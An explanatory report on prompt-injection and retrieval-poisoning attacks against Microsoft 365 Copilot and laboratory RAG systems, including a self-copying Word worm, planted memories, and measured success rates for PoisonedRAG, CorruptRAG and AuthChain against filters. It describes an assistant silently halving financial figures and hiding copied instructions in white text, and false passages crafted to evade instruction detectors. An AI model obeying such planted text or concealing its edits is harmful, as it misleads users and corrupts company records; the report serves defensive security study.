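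Permission changes may take much longer than deletions to take effect. The Texas researchers warn that if an owner shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before the recipient opens it, Copilot might keep answering from the indexed copy. However, they measured what happened after genuine content was deleted, not after access was withdrawn. Copilot's permission check, if up to date, should prevent such a leak.

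By contrast, Ali (2025), a customer, described in *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed* a custom assistant that kept answering users from a SharePoint site after they had lost access to it. Another member of Microsoft's external staff replied that permission changes can take 24 to 48 hours to reach the index, and suggested checking the configuration. This is a single report about an assistant built on Copilot, with no published diagnosis. The reply is informal advice, but 48 hours is about a thousand times as long as the longest survival in the Texas experiment.

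An administrator who suspects that a whole site contains poisoned files might try to hide it from Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that does this, but says it can need more than a week to take full effect on a site with more than 500,000 items. Even then, users can still find files they own or have recently used, so Bob might still get answers from a false report he had opened. Microsoft designed the setting to limit accidental exposure while a company reviews its permissions, and it is a poor emergency measure against one bad file. Deleting that file, after saving a copy as evidence, should work much sooner.

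Companies can also connect Copilot to data outside Microsoft 365. For most of these connections, Copilot used to update permissions only during a full pass over the data, which by default ran about once a day. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) announced more frequent updates. Microsoft is also previewing connections that read outside data live instead of copying it into the index. These should remove the indexing delay for that data, but a false record would still produce a false answer for as long as it existed.

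### When an employee saves the false answer

The more lasting danger is what RoyChowdhury and colleagues call a cascading attack, in which a user puts Copilot's false answer into a new document and Copilot later retrieves that document to answer someone else. The following hypothetical example uses their measured times and an invented fourth employee, Carol.

1. At 9:00 Eve saves her false report with an override instruction. There are 100 genuine files on the topic, so Copilot starts using her figures at about 9:01.
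2. At 9:30 Bob asks about jacket sales. Copilot tells him that revenue in North Whoville fell by 65%. He copies this into a memo about closing the region and saves it on a site that the finance department can read.
3. At 10:00 Eve deletes her report. Less than a minute later, Copilot has stopped using it.
4. The next day, when the index contains Bob's memo, Carol in finance asks Copilot how the jackets are selling. Copilot retrieves the memo and cites it.

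Carol's citation works and links to a real memo that Bob, the company's sales director, wrote in good faith, and Eve's name doesn't appear in either. Deleting Eve's file doesn't change Bob's memo, which will stay in the index until somebody finds and corrects it.

Bob's memo repeats the false figure but not the instruction to ignore other sources, so Copilot would probably show Carol both the memo and Alice's report, as it showed Bob both reports when Eve's contained no instruction. But this time the false figure comes from Alice's superior and is more recent, so Carol could easily conclude that Alice's report is out of date.

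More copies would make this worse. If the search passes five passages to the model, and five memos repeat Eve's figure in words close to Carol's question, Alice's report may be left out. Copilot would then give only the false figure, even if none of the memos contained instructions for it.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that an instruction not to cite sources could also keep the new document out of the citations. That would work only if the instruction were copied into the new document. Eve's instruction disappears from the index with her file, and an ordinary answer pasted into a memo would not include it.

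The paper's evidence for cascading is thin. It reports that two attacks can be combined, but its example is deleting a false report after an override had worked, which doesn't test whether a second employee receives a false answer from the first employee's document. Each step is plausible, and the survival table does include false information getting into new documents, but the paper gives no success rate for the full chain and doesn't measure how long it lasts.

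A case without an attacker supports part of this claim. *Will Microsoft 365 Copilot Errors and Hallucinations Eventually Corrupt the Microsoft Graph?* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) describes how its author saved a Copilot answer in a shared page and noticed a mistake in it about which folder receives certain deleted emails. He corrected the page and asked Copilot again in different words. Copilot cited the corrected page but repeated the mistake.

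So Copilot does use saved answers as sources, but the saved page was correct by the time the mistake came back. The author couldn't find the mistake in any of the other cited sources either, and concluded that it came from the language model itself. He warns that uncorrected errors will spread through company files and seem more credible as more documents repeat them. This prediction is reasonable, but the case doesn't demonstrate it. The case does show that correcting a document may not be enough to correct Copilot's answer, even when Copilot cites that document.

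A false answer may also persist in Copilot's memory. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, March 2026) explains that Copilot uses a person's chat history to infer a "durable body of insights" about them. Patton's examples of memories that users create themselves are preferences about writing style, and Copilot may never infer a memory that contains a false sales figure. If it did, deleting the planted file might not remove that memory, because the figure would also be in the chat history. The Texas measurements predate this description and do not cover memory.

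## Case reports from the live product, including halved figures in Word

When Bob pastes Eve's false sales figure into a memo, he doesn't copy her instruction to ignore other sources. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy (2026) demonstrated an attack on Copilot in Word in which the instruction is copied too. The attack still worked when Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published it on July 28, 2026, 144 days after he reported it to Microsoft.

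### One infected report, then another

In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site and hidden instructions in the file. The employee gives Copilot the analysis as a source for a financial report. Copilot alters the company's own figures and writes the hidden instructions into the report. When a colleague later uses that report as a source, Copilot does the same to the new document.

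The Hacker News reported that in the test, Copilot halved every financial figure in the draft and added the full instructions in white, eight-point text, without telling the user about either change. Måløy then had Copilot draft a second-quarter report with only the infected first-quarter report attached. Copilot again halved the figures and appended the instructions, even though the original file was not attached.

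One part of the hidden text instructed Copilot to change the figures. The other part instructed it to copy and conceal the instructions, under the pretext of tracking sources and keeping the document readable.

This attack needs no false content, unlike those with the false announcement and the bank details. The instruction applies to whatever genuine figures Copilot takes from its other sources, so the attacker doesn't have to know anything about the company's accounts. The files containing those figures can all be correct, because Copilot introduces the error while drafting.

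Halved figures are also hard to notice from the report alone. If the true figures are $8 million in revenue, $6 million in costs and $2 million in profit, the draft gives $4 million, $3 million and $1 million. The subtraction still works and the profit margin is still 25%, so a reader has to compare at least one amount with the accounts to find the error.

A second report could expose the change or make it more harmful. If revenue was $8 million in both quarters, Copilot might take the first quarter's already halved figure of $4 million from the infected report and halve it again to $2 million, but halve the second quarter's figure only once, to $4 million. Revenue would then appear to have doubled when it had not changed.

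### Why the model can read invisible text

White text on a white page is still stored in a Word file, along with its color and size settings. According to Måløy, Word strips out color and font size before it sends the text to the language model, so the hidden sentences arrive as plain text like everything else. The model therefore can't use the white lettering as a warning sign that somebody hid them.

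The copying makes the attack harder to trace, much as Carol's citation led only to Bob's memo. An investigator can't connect the second-quarter report to the market analysis without knowing which files Copilot used for the first-quarter draft. IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word* points out that people may also check an internal report less carefully, because a recent one looks more reliable than an outside attachment.

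Måløy proposes that generated documents include a record of their sources and the model's changes. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* notes that such a record would help trace an infection but wouldn't prevent one. Copilot reproduced the instructions in full in the test, so a company that found one infected file could also search for the same wording in others, though an attacker might tell Copilot to vary it.

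### What the attack needs each time

An infected document spreads only when someone asks Copilot to draft or edit a document and Copilot reads the infected file as part of that task. The user can attach the file, or Copilot can select it from OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for a person's work files, when Work IQ searches for relevant material.

Måløy also tested the second route. Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report, found the malicious market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it, although the employee had never chosen that file. This weakens Måløy's advice to review every attached document before starting a draft, because nobody can review in advance a file that Copilot picks during the draft. A reader could also miss white text in a file they did open.

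Whether an infection grows depends on how often people reuse reports and how often the attack works. Suppose colleagues use each infected report as a source for three new drafts. If the attack works in half of them, each infected report produces 1.5 more on average, and the fourth generation contains about five infected reports. If it works in one draft out of five, the average is 0.6 and the infection tends to die out. The Hacker News gives no success rate that would show which case is more realistic.

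Måløy describes his work as among the first public demonstrations of such a worm moving through documents in a mainstream office suite. He credits an earlier project, Morris II, with demonstrating prompts that copy themselves among AI email assistants. Willison (2026) had often seen hidden white text, for instance in job applications, but this was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

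### Two mitigations and what followed

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days and extended the period twice. His timeline and the later news reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack, with videos and steps for reproducing it |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behavior and begins work on mitigations |
| April 3 | Microsoft releases the first mitigation, a new editing feature called Edit with Copilot |
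| April 9 | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works but a new version does |
| June 8 | Microsoft asks him to delay publication until July 15 |
| July 14 | Microsoft releases the second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| July 15 | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | The class of attack still works, and Måløy publishes |

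The first mitigation blocked one wording but left the weakness in place. The second is harder to judge because Måløy's July 15 test used a newer model than GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had just installed, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have responded to the same text. Still, it shows that moving to a newer model didn't reliably solve the problem.

Microsoft's confirmation makes this evidence stronger than a researcher's video alone. But the timeline lists manipulating financial figures as a new task in the April version, so the behavior Microsoft confirmed on March 31 may not have included halved figures. Måløy has withheld his exact wording to avoid helping attackers, which makes it harder for other researchers to repeat the test.

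Microsoft's public statement is more optimistic than Måløy's account. Infobae's *Un malware oculto en Word puede engañar a la IA de Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft told The Register it had addressed the reported findings and uses safeguards at several points to block malicious instructions. The two accounts could both be accurate if "the reported findings" means the particular texts Måløy submitted. His claim is about the whole class of attack, and Microsoft doesn't say in the statement that it has fixed that.

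Måløy doubts that blocking individual texts can fix the vulnerability. A model has to process a passage to decide whether it is malicious, and by then the passage may already be influencing the decision. That makes a complete fix difficult, but an organization can't infer from it how many attacks a good filter would miss.

Microsoft does not seem to have announced a specific fix for the Word attack since July. When Måløy published, The Hacker News found no Microsoft advisory or CVE number (a public identifier for a security flaw) for it. Microsoft has since added a control for email. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) explains that administrators can now stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. In August the control was in preview and off by default. It could block the route that the bank-details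 attack used, but Copilot would then also be unable to use genuine emails from customers and suppliers in its answers. It wouldn't stop an attack hidden in a market analysis that an employee had downloaded from a website.

### False summaries and planted memories

Måløy's earlier work on email also produced false answers. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how hidden instructions in external emails affected Copilot in Outlook. Copilot changed the times of appointments in a daily summary and put internal material into replies addressed to the attacker. It also reported that the organization was under cyberattack, after the email imitated the result of a check by one of Copilot's own tools. This fake tool result resembles the fake document labels in the bank-details attack.

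The fix for these attacks gives full protection only if the customer turns on a setting. Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (July 14, 2026) tells administrators to enable external sender tagging so that Microsoft's mitigations can isolate untrusted content before Copilot receives it. Copilot can then treat outside email differently, which Zenity said it failed to do in 2024.

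The advisory rates the possible harm to confidentiality as high and to integrity, meaning the correctness of data, as low. Those ratings fit the leaked material in the replies better than the false cyberattack report, which could send a security team into an expensive emergency response. Microsoft rated a tampering flaw from May, CVE-2026-42893, as high harm to integrity and none to confidentiality, according to the record reproduced in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft therefore does register some flaws that involve no data theft. The record doesn't include what an attacker could alter, so it is not evidence of a false answer.

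Results can differ between Microsoft's programs, so a single test in one is weak evidence about the others. The security company Permiso planted instructions in an email and asked Copilot to summarize it. In the simplest test, Outlook's summary feature detected the suspicious content and refused. With a more realistic email, the feature became less predictable, and some summaries contained traces of the planted text. Copilot's chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to produce a normal-looking summary with the attacker's addition.

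Attacks like Permiso's also appear in the public registers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes CVE-2026-26133, published in March, as a flaw that lets hidden text in files or emails manipulate Copilot's summaries. The entry warns of phishing, in which an attacker uses a summary the employee trusts to get them to do something harmful.

In another of Måløy's attacks, disclosed in June, a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" function save an unwanted memory. iTnews says the memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it by hand. Microsoft fixed this for every tenant without any action by customers. The case makes the risk of a lasting false answer more concrete, although an unwanted memory need not contain a false fact about the company.

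### Data theft as indirect evidence

Three better-known attacks used Copilot to steal data. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected any customers. SearchLeak began when the victim clicked a malicious link that told Copilot to search their emails and files, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft patched it in early June 2026, before the public disclosure on June 15. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three more attack routes, which researchers disclosed in December and Microsoft had patched between September 17 and November 15. ReLeak is the most relevant to false answers because, as in the bank-details attack, the malicious email could sit unopened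 until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request. SearchLeak is less relevant to planted documents because its instruction came in the link. These cases show that Copilot remained exposed to text from attackers well into 2026, but they don't measure how often such text corrupts an answer.

### Misuse outside tests

There appears to be no public record of an organization losing money or making a bad decision because an attacker corrupted a Microsoft 365 Copilot answer. Måløy's disclosure reports no attacks by criminals. Microsoft marked the Outlook flaw as not exploited, and Cato knew of no use of ReLeak outside its research.

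However, people have tried to bias AI assistants for profit. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were real businesses seeking customers, so this is observed misuse.

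Microsoft's count of prompts and the companies behind them is still evidence of attempts rather than of a documented loss. It doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone bought a product because of it. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* goes further and describes the technique as permanently skewing recommendations, where Microsoft writes of attempts. These prompts also arrive through a link that the user clicks, rather than through a company email or file that Copilot retrieves.

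Memory attacks have also turned up in tests of Microsoft's consumer product. The security company Varonis found a chain of flaws, called CoSnitch, that let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains. According to Breached.company (2026), the flaws affected only the personal version of Copilot, Microsoft patched them on August 18, and there was no evidence of exploitation.

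The lack of documented losses is only weak evidence that none have occurred. An employee who notices a halved figure may assume Copilot or a colleague made an ordinary mistake. If an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details and then paid a criminal, investigators would find a fraudulent email and a transfer, and might record the case as ordinary invoice fraud. They would learn of Copilot's part only if the employee mentioned it or someone examined the chat history.

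## Success rates measured in laboratory retrieval systems

Zenity and Måløy showed that attacks on Copilot can work, but not how often. Researchers who build their own retrieval system can measure how often an attack succeeds, because they control the documents and the model and can repeat the attack on a hundred questions. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted five short texts per question in collections of millions of texts and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They posted the preprint in February 2024 and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

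### The attack as an optimization problem

The attacker starts with M questions and picks a false answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ. D is the original collection, G is the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G) is the set of passages that the search returns from the two combined. The attacker wants the G that maximizes

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the attack works.

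An attacker who can't see the collection or the model's internals can't solve this directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions on each planted text P, the same two that Zenity Labs describe:

- Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q, D ∪ G), meaning that P is among the passages the search returns.
- Generation: LLM(Q, {P}) = R, meaning that the model gives the false answer when P is the only passage it receives.

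The generation condition tests a text on its own, so a text can meet it and still fail when a genuine report is also present, as Eve's plain false report did in the Texas experiment.

Each planted text has two parts, one for each condition. The first resembles the question, and the second states the false answer in ordinary prose. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually within three attempts.

Jane followed much the same plan in the Zenity demonstration, using a chatbot to write the false statement. But she planted one file instead of five texts, and no genuine document competed with it. Her success therefore comes close to testing the two conditions alone, and the laboratory results are more informative about what happens when the system also holds a correct document.

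### What the researchers counted

Zou and colleagues used three public collections that other researchers use to test question answering. They attacked 100 questions in each, all with short factual answers, and the search passed the five closest passages to the model. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the model and an attacker who has no access to the search system (a "black-box" attack):

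| Collection | Texts | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Across all eight models they tried, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the black-box rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

The size of the collection gave almost no protection. In a separate test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack worked on 94% to 100% of the questions. The number of passages on the same point matters more, because passages about other subjects don't compete with a planted one. A huge SharePoint archive therefore doesn't by itself make a company safer.

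The researchers automatically counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's output, then checked this method by reading the answers themselves. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 was 97% by the automatic count and 92% by the manual one. Against PaLM 2, the rates were 97% and 98%, so the automatic method is roughly accurate.

The automatic method is looser than the standard in the Texas experiment, though. If Copilot gives Bob both Alice's figures and Eve's, the automatic method counts that as a success, whereas RoyChowdhury and colleagues counted it as a failure. The model in the laboratory system was instructed to answer briefly, which probably made such double answers less common. The system also showed no citations, so we can't tell from these rates whether a reader could have spotted the source.

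### Five places to fill

Suppose Bob asks how fleece jackets sold in Whoville, and the search gives the model five passages. If Eve has planted five texts that are all closer to his question than Alice's report, the search selects those five and the model never receives Alice's figures.

If Eve has planted only one text, it takes one place and four genuine passages take the others. Her text now has to prevail against whatever they contain. An appendix to the preprint, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), gives the black-box success rate for each possible number of planted texts among the five:

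| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the differences between collections in the first row could easily be chance. The rise from the top row to the bottom row is far too large to be chance.

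The success rate in the first row is surprisingly high, since a model that picked one of the five passages at random and repeated its answer would have chosen the planted text only 20% of the time. One reason is that genuine passages don't always contain the answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at 50 Natural Questions searches with no attack and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the five passages were relevant. In Bob's case, the four genuine passages might be Alice's report, the washing instructions, a jacket catalogue and last year's forecast, so only one of them would really compete with Eve's text.

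Giving the model more passages protects against the attack only if the extra ones contain the right answer. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of passages from five to 50, their five planted texts made up about a tenth of the text given to the model, and the attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

### Making one text enough

Zenity's attacks each used a single file or email, and an employee who saves one memo about jackets is harder to notice than one who saves five near-identical memos. Two single-text attacks from 2025 are therefore closer to the Copilot cases than the five-text version of PoisonedRAG.

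The first attack is CorruptRAG, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The attacker states the true answer in the planted text, calls it outdated, and claims that newer information supports the false one. This requires knowing the true answer, as Eve does. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text to read more naturally.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, developed the other attack, AuthChain. Its text covers every element of the question, so it looks more complete than passages that cover only some of them. It also attributes the false claim to a respected institution and gives it a recent date.

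The table compares these attacks with PoisonedRAG when each attacker may plant only one text. The first four rows are for GPT-4o-mini, and the last two are averages over six models.

| Attack | Measured by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Planted instruction | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 85% | 95% | 87% |
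| CorruptRAG, first version | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| PoisonedRAG | Chang and colleagues | 56% | 60% | 45% |
| AuthChain | Chang and colleagues | 78% | 87% | 82% |

In Zou and colleagues' experiments with five planted texts, planted instructions worked in 62% of the Natural Questions cases, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG's false content. With one planted text, instructions worked more often than false content, probably because five false passages can displace accurate ones, while with a single false passage the model can also read competing passages. In the Texas experiment, too, Eve's single false report failed without an instruction and worked with one.

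CorruptRAG achieves much of the effect of an override instruction without containing an explicit command, which makes it harder to catch with filters that look for commands. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model screen the retrieved passages for explicit instructions. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of the planted instructions and cut that attack's success rate to 6%. It flagged only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% of the time. Company files often say that an earlier figure is out of date, so a filter strict enough to catch such statements would also block many honest corrections.

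Chang and colleagues tested the effect of apparent authority separately. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and mixed false documents with true ones. When three quarters of the documents were true, plain false documents misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions. When the false documents carried an institution's endorsement and a recent date, the rate was 46.1%. Giving some weight to authority and recency is reasonable, but GPT-4o had no way to check either.

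These figures depend heavily on experimental details. Two studies tested one PoisonedRAG text against GPT-4o on the MS-MARCO collection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 61%, while Chang and colleagues measured 25%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Chang and colleagues searched the output for the attacker's exact words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model judge each answer, after finding that exact matching gave 58% in a case where human readers gave 73%. That 15-point difference is too small to explain the whole 36-point gap. The planted texts and the target questions may also have differed.

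### When the collection contains more right answers

All these experiments ran on collections that often hold only one passage with the correct answer. To test the effect of having more, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made a medium and a large expansion of each of five standard collections by adding texts that contain the correct answers. They ran 13 attacks on all 15 collections, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and five retrieved passages.

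| Collection | Version | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Original | 62% | 88% |
| | Medium expansion | 11% | 50% |
| | Large expansion | 3% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 81% | 99% |
| | Medium expansion | 20% | 47% |
| | Large expansion | 5% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | Original | 81% | 96% |
| | Medium expansion | 30% | 66% |
| | Large expansion | 8% | 44% |

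The added texts weakened the attacks by pushing planted texts out of the five retrieved passages and contradicting those that remained. The retrieval scores for Natural Questions help separate the two effects. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's texts still made up almost half of the retrieved passages, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. In the large expansion, they made up about one in five, and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text in five. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the quality of the other four passages seems to account for most of the difference.

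The rewritten version of CorruptRAG held up best in the expanded collections. The first version, which had been nearly as effective in the original collections, fell to 14% and then to zero on Natural Questions, mostly because the search stopped finding its texts. According to the paper's introduction, the first version survived the expansions, but the paper's results point to the rewritten one. Several of the researchers had also developed CorruptRAG, the strongest attack in their comparison. The retrieval scores imply that they planted five texts per question for every attack, so the comparison doesn't measure what a single CorruptRAG text would do in an expanded collection.

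In a test that comes closer to this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues planted one text, added five correct texts for each question and had the search return ten passages. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while the rewritten CorruptRAG text fell only from 95% to 81%. Accurate duplicates therefore defend well against a plain false statement but poorly against one that gives a reason to disregard them.

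In the benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues also measured a lower success rate for PoisonedRAG than Zou and colleagues had originally reported, 62% instead of 97%. Both experiments used the Natural Questions collection, and planted texts filled 96% of the places in both. Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest that different model settings are the reason, since Google has withdrawn PaLM 2. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues also got 97% with GPT-4.

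Newer models were not much safer. The researchers judged Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most resistant of ten models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. Their results support this mainly for planted instructions, which succeeded 65% of the time with Claude and 94% with GPT-4o. The first version of CorruptRAG succeeded 85% of the time with both, so training a model to distrust commands in documents doesn't seem to teach it which of two statements is true.

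Zhang, Xin and colleagues judged all seven defenses in their benchmark inadequate. Two that look for abnormal text did almost nothing on Natural Questions, since a fluent false statement isn't abnormal. With another, which asks the model to explain which passages support its answer, PoisonedRAG still had a 57% success rate. The best defense, TrustRAG, combines filtering with changes to how the model uses the passages. It cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG to about 5%, but the system still answered only about 70% of the questions correctly. TrustRAG also seems to lower accuracy itself. Against one attack that had failed completely, accuracy was 99% without the defense and 82% with it.

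### Planted pictures of pages

Some newer retrieval systems search screenshots of document pages instead of extracted text, which lets them use charts and layout. In *One Pic Is All It Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems with a single planted image. One attack aimed to spread a false answer to a chosen question or group of questions. The other, "universal" attack aimed to make the system useless by disrupting its answers to any question.

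The targeted attack worked whether or not attackers knew the system's inner workings, but the universal attack worked only when they did. An image that comes up for every question has to resemble all of them at once, which is much harder to arrange without seeing how the search scores it.

Microsoft describes Copilot's tenant-wide index as covering text-based files, so this attack may not currently apply to it. The attack still suggests that moving from text to page images would not remove the problem. That move would also make some filters less useful, because a filter that reads only text can miss the content of an image.

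### What carries over to Copilot

The best-supported lesson for Copilot is that a false claim does well when the genuine answer is missing or appears once, and badly when several retrieved passages agree on the truth. In company files, last quarter's sales may appear in a report, a slide deck and several emails, as in an expanded collection, while a supplier's bank account may appear in only one record, as in an original collection. The questions on which a false answer can do the most direct financial harm may therefore have the least protection. Company files also contain old drafts and superseded prices, so more documents on a subject do not always mean more correct ones.

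These percentages don't carry over to Copilot. The laboratory systems mostly used one public search model, without Copilot's word matching, signals about colleagues or permission checks. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many passages reach Copilot's model. *One Shot Dominance* lists private collections with strict access controls as untested. None of the text experiments used a company's own files or a model from 2026.

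Some of the differences should make attacks on Copilot less likely to succeed. Bob asks his question in his own words, while the basic laboratory tests used the exact question the attacker had prepared for. Rewording the question reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%, though it barely affected AuthChain. Earlier conversation had a larger effect. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before the HotpotQA question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61%. They suspect the dialogue supplied evidence for the true answer. Microsoft's filters, which the laboratory systems lacked, may also block some attacks.

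Other differences favor the attacker. Language models are trained on Wikipedia, which sometimes helps them resist planted text. In one of Zou and colleagues' failed attempts, GPT-3.5 gave the correct name of a chemical although the planted text supported another. That training would not cover a company's private figures, such as jacket sales in Whoville. AstuteRAG, a defense that Chang and colleagues tested, compares the passages with what the model learned in training. It cut AuthChain's average success to between 29% and 41%, but it would have little to compare private figures against. The attacker may also know more than the laboratory rules allowed. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker could not send questions to the search system, while anyone can buy Copilot and test attacks on it, and an insider like Eve can read many of the competing documents.

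A company that wants a success rate for its own setup would have to measure it by planting harmless false statements in a test tenant and asking Copilot about them. It would need to ask many questions, because even if an attack fails on all 100 questions, its true success rate could still be about 3%. An attack with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing every time.

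## What filters, permissions and source tracking have been shown to stop

Microsoft's 2025 account of its defenses gives no attack success rate for Copilot. It distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses, but says that detecting injected instructions deterministically is still an open research problem. It therefore relies on probabilistic defenses to keep planted instructions from influencing the model, and on deterministic ones to limit the damage if that fails, for example by blocking known ways of sending data out. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organizations to assume that injection is inevitable and design systems that contain it. Containment works less well when the attack produces a false answer, because the answer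 itself is the harm.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

Microsoft's main detection tool is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It examines the user's prompt and the retrieved documents, and the application then has to block flagged content or take other defensive action. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft says such classifiers help protect Copilot but may not be available in every Copilot scenario.

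The bank-details email contains several signs of an attack that a classifier could detect: imitation source labels, text disguised as a correction from the user, and an instruction to rely on this email alone. Eve's false sales report contains only one suspicious sentence, the override that tells Copilot to ignore other documents.

Without that sentence, the report contains only the claim that fleece revenue in North Whoville fell by 65%. Alice might have written the same words after a bad quarter. A classifier that looks for instructions has nothing to detect, and a stricter setting wouldn't help, because the problem is that the figure doesn't match the company's accounts. The same is true of an outsider's email that politely states a new account number without any instructions.

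Catching the override instruction still helps when a genuine document exists. If a filter removed only that instruction, Eve would be left with the attack that failed in the Texas experiment, where Copilot showed Bob both reports. If the filter blocked the whole file, it would remove her figures too. RoyChowdhury and colleagues recommend screening documents this way, but warn that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks and block some legitimate questions.

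### The LLMail-Inject challenge

Microsoft tested its classifier and several other defenses in a public contest that ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. In the levels closest to Copilot, the user asked about a topic and the assistant searched a mailbox for the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to be among those ten, get past the defenses and make the assistant send the right content to the right address.

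Contestants knew which defenses they faced and received feedback on every attempt, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply. 839 people made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 different texts. In the main round, fewer than 1% of 370,724 attempts succeeded completely.

That percentage overstates how well the defenses worked, because contestants made many failed attempts, which carried no penalty. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of teams that eventually beat each defense. The table gives this share for the level in which the email had to extract a financial figure, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The numbers of attempts are averages over all four levels. For the last column, the researchers reran the detectors on 25,323 emails from the main round that had triggered the sending tool.

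| Defense | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught in the rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Shield (Microsoft's classifier) | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 53% | Not given | Does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker (looks for a change of task in the model's internal activity) | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Judge (a second language model that looks for injections) | 32% | 506 | 99% |
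| Combination | 17% | Not given | 99.8% |

Microsoft's classifier was the weakest detector. An updated version caught 68% of the same emails but only 49% of those from the second round. Many successful attack emails read like ordinary work correspondence, which is also full of requests. The language-model judge did much better, but each check requires an extra model call.

The average of 89 attempts overstates how many most teams needed to beat the classifier. The standard deviation was 426, so a few teams that made very many attempts must have pulled the average up. An attacker could hardly send one employee 89 suspicious emails, but could make most of the attempts on a rented copy of the product.

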